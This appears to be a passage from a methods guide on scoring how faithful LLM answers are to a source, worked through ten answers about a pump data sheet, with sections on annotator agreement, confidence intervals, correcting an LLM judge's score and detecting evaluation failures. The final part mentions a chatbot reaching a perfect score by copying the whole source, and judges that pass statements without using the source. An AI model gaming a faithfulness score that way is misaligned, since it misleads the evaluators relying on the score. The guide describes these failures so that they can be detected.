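| Decomposition | 13 of 17 statements | 0.76 |
| Decomposition, counting only fully supported answers | 6 of 10 answers | 0.60 |
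| Protocol, strict setting | 3 of 10 answers | 0.30 |

The example deliberately includes every kind of fault, so the size of these gaps is no guide to real output.

All three methods pass answers 1, 2 and 3. In answer 3, only "over 20 days" remains after step 4. It passes because 500 hours is about 20.8 days, and pauses in the test would only make it last longer. "Ran non-stop for over 20 days" would fail, because the data sheet doesn't rule out pauses.

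Answer 4 passes only under decomposition. Three housings and two gaskets make six possible pairs, and the data sheet describes one of them as built. "The other version" singles out one of the remaining five, the steel housing with the rubber gasket. Decomposition splits the answer into a version with a steel housing and a version with a rubber gasket, each of which has a basis in the data sheet. The answer fails under entailment because the data sheet could be true even if nobody ever made that pair. "The housing can also be steel, and the gasket can also be rubber" would pass all three methods.

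Answer 5 passes under entailment and decomposition because the pump did run for 500 hours without leaking. It fails under the protocol because it omits the test temperature. A customer would expect heat to affect a gasket, and without the temperature may assume the result also holds at 90 °C. If the ten answers formed a single summary, a reader would probably understand from the earlier sentences that the test was at 60 °C, and answer 5 would pass.

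Answer 7 passes under entailment and decomposition because aluminium and steel are metals. But a customer who reads "metal" may order a brass housing, which the data sheet doesn't list. Answer 6 fails under every method because the data sheet mentions only silicone and rubber.

Answers 8 and 10 fail under both entailment and the protocol, but decomposition gives each half credit. Answer 8 gets credit for stating that the gasket is silicone, although the customer presumably asked why it is silicone. Answer 10 gets credit for the 500 hours, but its wrong temperature could lead someone to install the pump where it will fail.

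Answer 9 is true, because steel is denser than aluminium. It still fails under all three methods if the checker uses only the data sheet, since a reader can understand the whole sheet without knowing the metals' densities.

Real checkers make mistakes that this table leaves out. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a company's cash flows for 2016 were 262, −472 and −102 million dollars, and the statement to check correctly gave the net change as −312 million. Five of the six verifiers rejected it, and three of those had subtracted the wrong year-end balances instead of adding the cash flows. A verifier that makes such errors might well reject the 20 days in answer 3.

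### When to use a looser setting

A looser setting makes sense when mistakes are cheap, when the output describes particular events and doesn't give instructions, or when readers can see the supporting passage beside each statement. It should still fail contradicted and invented statements, and it should relax the rules only for the following faults:

- An unsupported combination passes if the reader would recognise it as something the source offers.
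- A dropped condition passes if the statement reports a past event and doesn't present the result as a general rule.
- A generalised statement passes if the source entails it.

Under these rules, answers 4, 5 and 7 also pass, and the score rises from 3/10 to 6/10. Answer 6 still fails because the source doesn't entail it. The same six answers are fully supported under decomposition, but the two methods can differ. For example, a summary that swaps the drugs a source recommends for asthma and hay fever fails even the looser setting but could pass decomposition.

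Evaluators need to decide separately whether to allow statements that rely on outside knowledge. A travel assistant may be more useful if it adds that a museum closes on Mondays, but a contract summary shouldn't add outside facts.

Ding and colleagues rank their labels from contradicting to explicitly supported and move the cut-off up or down. A ranking works less well for this test, because a dropped condition isn't always worse than a combination. But the labels here record each fault, so an evaluator can calculate the strict and the looser score from the same annotations and publish both. The evaluator should decide in advance which is the main result.

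### Agreement between two annotators

Suppose a second annotator labels the ten pump answers and differs from the first only in passing answer 5 as an accurate report of the test. The two annotators then agree on nine of the ten verdicts. The first passes 3 answers and the second passes 4, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two annotators, is (0.90 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.78.

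That looks good, but ten answers are far too few. A common approximation for the standard error, used for example in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, is:

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ (n × (1 − chance agreement)²))

The 95% confidence interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the pump answers, it runs from 0.38 to 1.19, although kappa can't be higher than 1.

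A more realistic sample has 200 statements:

| | Second annotator passes | Second annotator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator passes | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| First annotator fails | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

- Observed agreement is (150 + 26) ÷ 200 = 0.88.
- Chance agreement is 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.692.
- Kappa is (0.88 − 0.692) ÷ (1 − 0.692) = 0.61.
- The standard error is 0.075, so the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.76.

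By the usual conventions, that covers everything from moderate to substantial agreement. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 statements.

Kappa can also be low when one label is very common, even if annotators agree on nearly everything. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from judgments, raters gave exactly the same score 78.6% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had the same problem, so it reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to a dominant label.

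Faithfulness data are often skewed towards passes, because good models make few errors. Suppose both annotators pass 184 of 200 statements, both fail 4, and each fails 6 that the other passes. The raw agreement is 94%, kappa is 0.37 and AC1 is 0.93. AC1 is misleadingly high for this purpose, because the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 16 statements that at least one of them failed. An evaluator should also report that they agreed on 4 of 16, since the evaluation is meant to find unsupported statements.

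After measuring agreement, the annotators can discuss their differences and settle on one verdict per statement. If most of the differences concern one label, the instructions for it probably need revising.

### Sampling error in the score

Suppose the annotators settle on 160 supported statements out of 200, a score of 80%. The textbook confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, for example, the textbook interval has no width at all, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. With p as the score, n as the number of statements and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

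(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The statistics package described in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the pump example.

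The Wilson formula assumes that statements are independent, but statements from the same output share a source and often a mistake. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), accounting for trials that shared a prompt made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. The effect may be smaller for summaries, since Ding and colleagues found only a weak link between the labels of consecutive sentences.

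The usual adjustment is to divide n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of statements per output and r is the correlation between them. If the 200 statements come from 20 summaries with ten statements each, and r is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 71 independent statements. The interval then runs from 69% to 88%. An evaluator can avoid this adjustment by drawing one random statement from each of 200 outputs, but then can't tell how many whole outputs are free of errors.

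### Correcting an LLM judge's score

If an LLM judge does most of the work, its own mistakes shift the score, and a larger sample doesn't help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that uses a smaller set of human labels:

corrected score = (judge's pass rate + c − 1) ÷ (c + s − 1)

Here s is the share of supported statements that the judge passes, and c is the share of unsupported statements that it catches.

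Suppose a judge passes 730 of 1,000 statements. People then label another 200 and find 100 supported and 100 unsupported. The judge passes 95 of the supported statements and rejects 60 of the unsupported ones. The corrected score is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.60.

A Wilson interval on the judge's raw score runs from 70% to 76%. The corrected interval, which also allows for uncertainty about the judge, runs from 50% to 70%. The raw interval is much narrower, but it doesn't contain the corrected score.

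The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both sets of statements, which may not hold across models. If one model mostly invents details and another mostly drops conditions, a judge that often misses dropped conditions will score the second model too favorably. Labeling a separate sample for each model is safest.

The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected judge scores were most likely to produce a false difference between two systems when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

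The judge can still save a lot of human work. GPT-5 with retrieval labelled more than 60% of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' benchmark "explicitly supported", and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. An evaluator could accept most such labels after a spot check and have people examine the rest. But the spot check has to include step 6, to catch dropped conditions.

### Signs that the evaluation is failing

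An average score can look normal while the judge makes systematic mistakes. The simplest safeguard is to mix in control statements whose correct labels the evaluator already knows.

A judge that accepts true facts missing from the source will pass answer 9. The evaluator can check for this fault by testing the judge on true statements that the source doesn't contain, or by changing a detail in the source. If the data sheet is changed to list the gasket as cork and the judge still passes "silicone", it isn't relying on the source. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 label statements, it tended to accept true facts that were missing from the source and to reject conclusions that the source justified. They added right and wrong examples to the prompt and took the majority label from five runs. The examples probably matter more for this fault, because a majority vote removes random slips but not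 a mistake the judge makes every time.

A judge that rejects paraphrase will fail answer 2 because "leak-free" isn't in the data sheet. Such a judge's pass rate falls as the wording moves away from the source, even though the meaning stays the same. To measure this, the evaluator can write two versions of each control statement, one close to the source and one in different words, and compare the verdicts. The evaluator can also compare the verdicts on each original sentence and its restated version. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a verifier rejected a sentence about "this initiative" but accepted a rewrite that named the park project.

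Some citations are on the right subject but don't bear on the statement. For answer 8, a model might cite "The pump has an aluminium housing and a silicone gasket", which is genuine but gives no reason for the choice. A program that only checks whether the quotation exists will accept it. Step 4 exposes the problem because the important part of the statement remains after the crossing out. The evaluator can also swap the citation for another sentence about the gasket. If the judge's explanation hardly changes, the judge probably isn't using the citation.

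A model can also score well by copying. A chatbot that answers every question with the full data sheet gets a perfect score, since all its statements are explicit. Signs of copying are long runs of words shared with the source, outputs nearly as long as the source, and almost no implicit statements. The evaluator should publish the output's length and its overlap with the source next to the score, and check separately whether the output answers the user's question.
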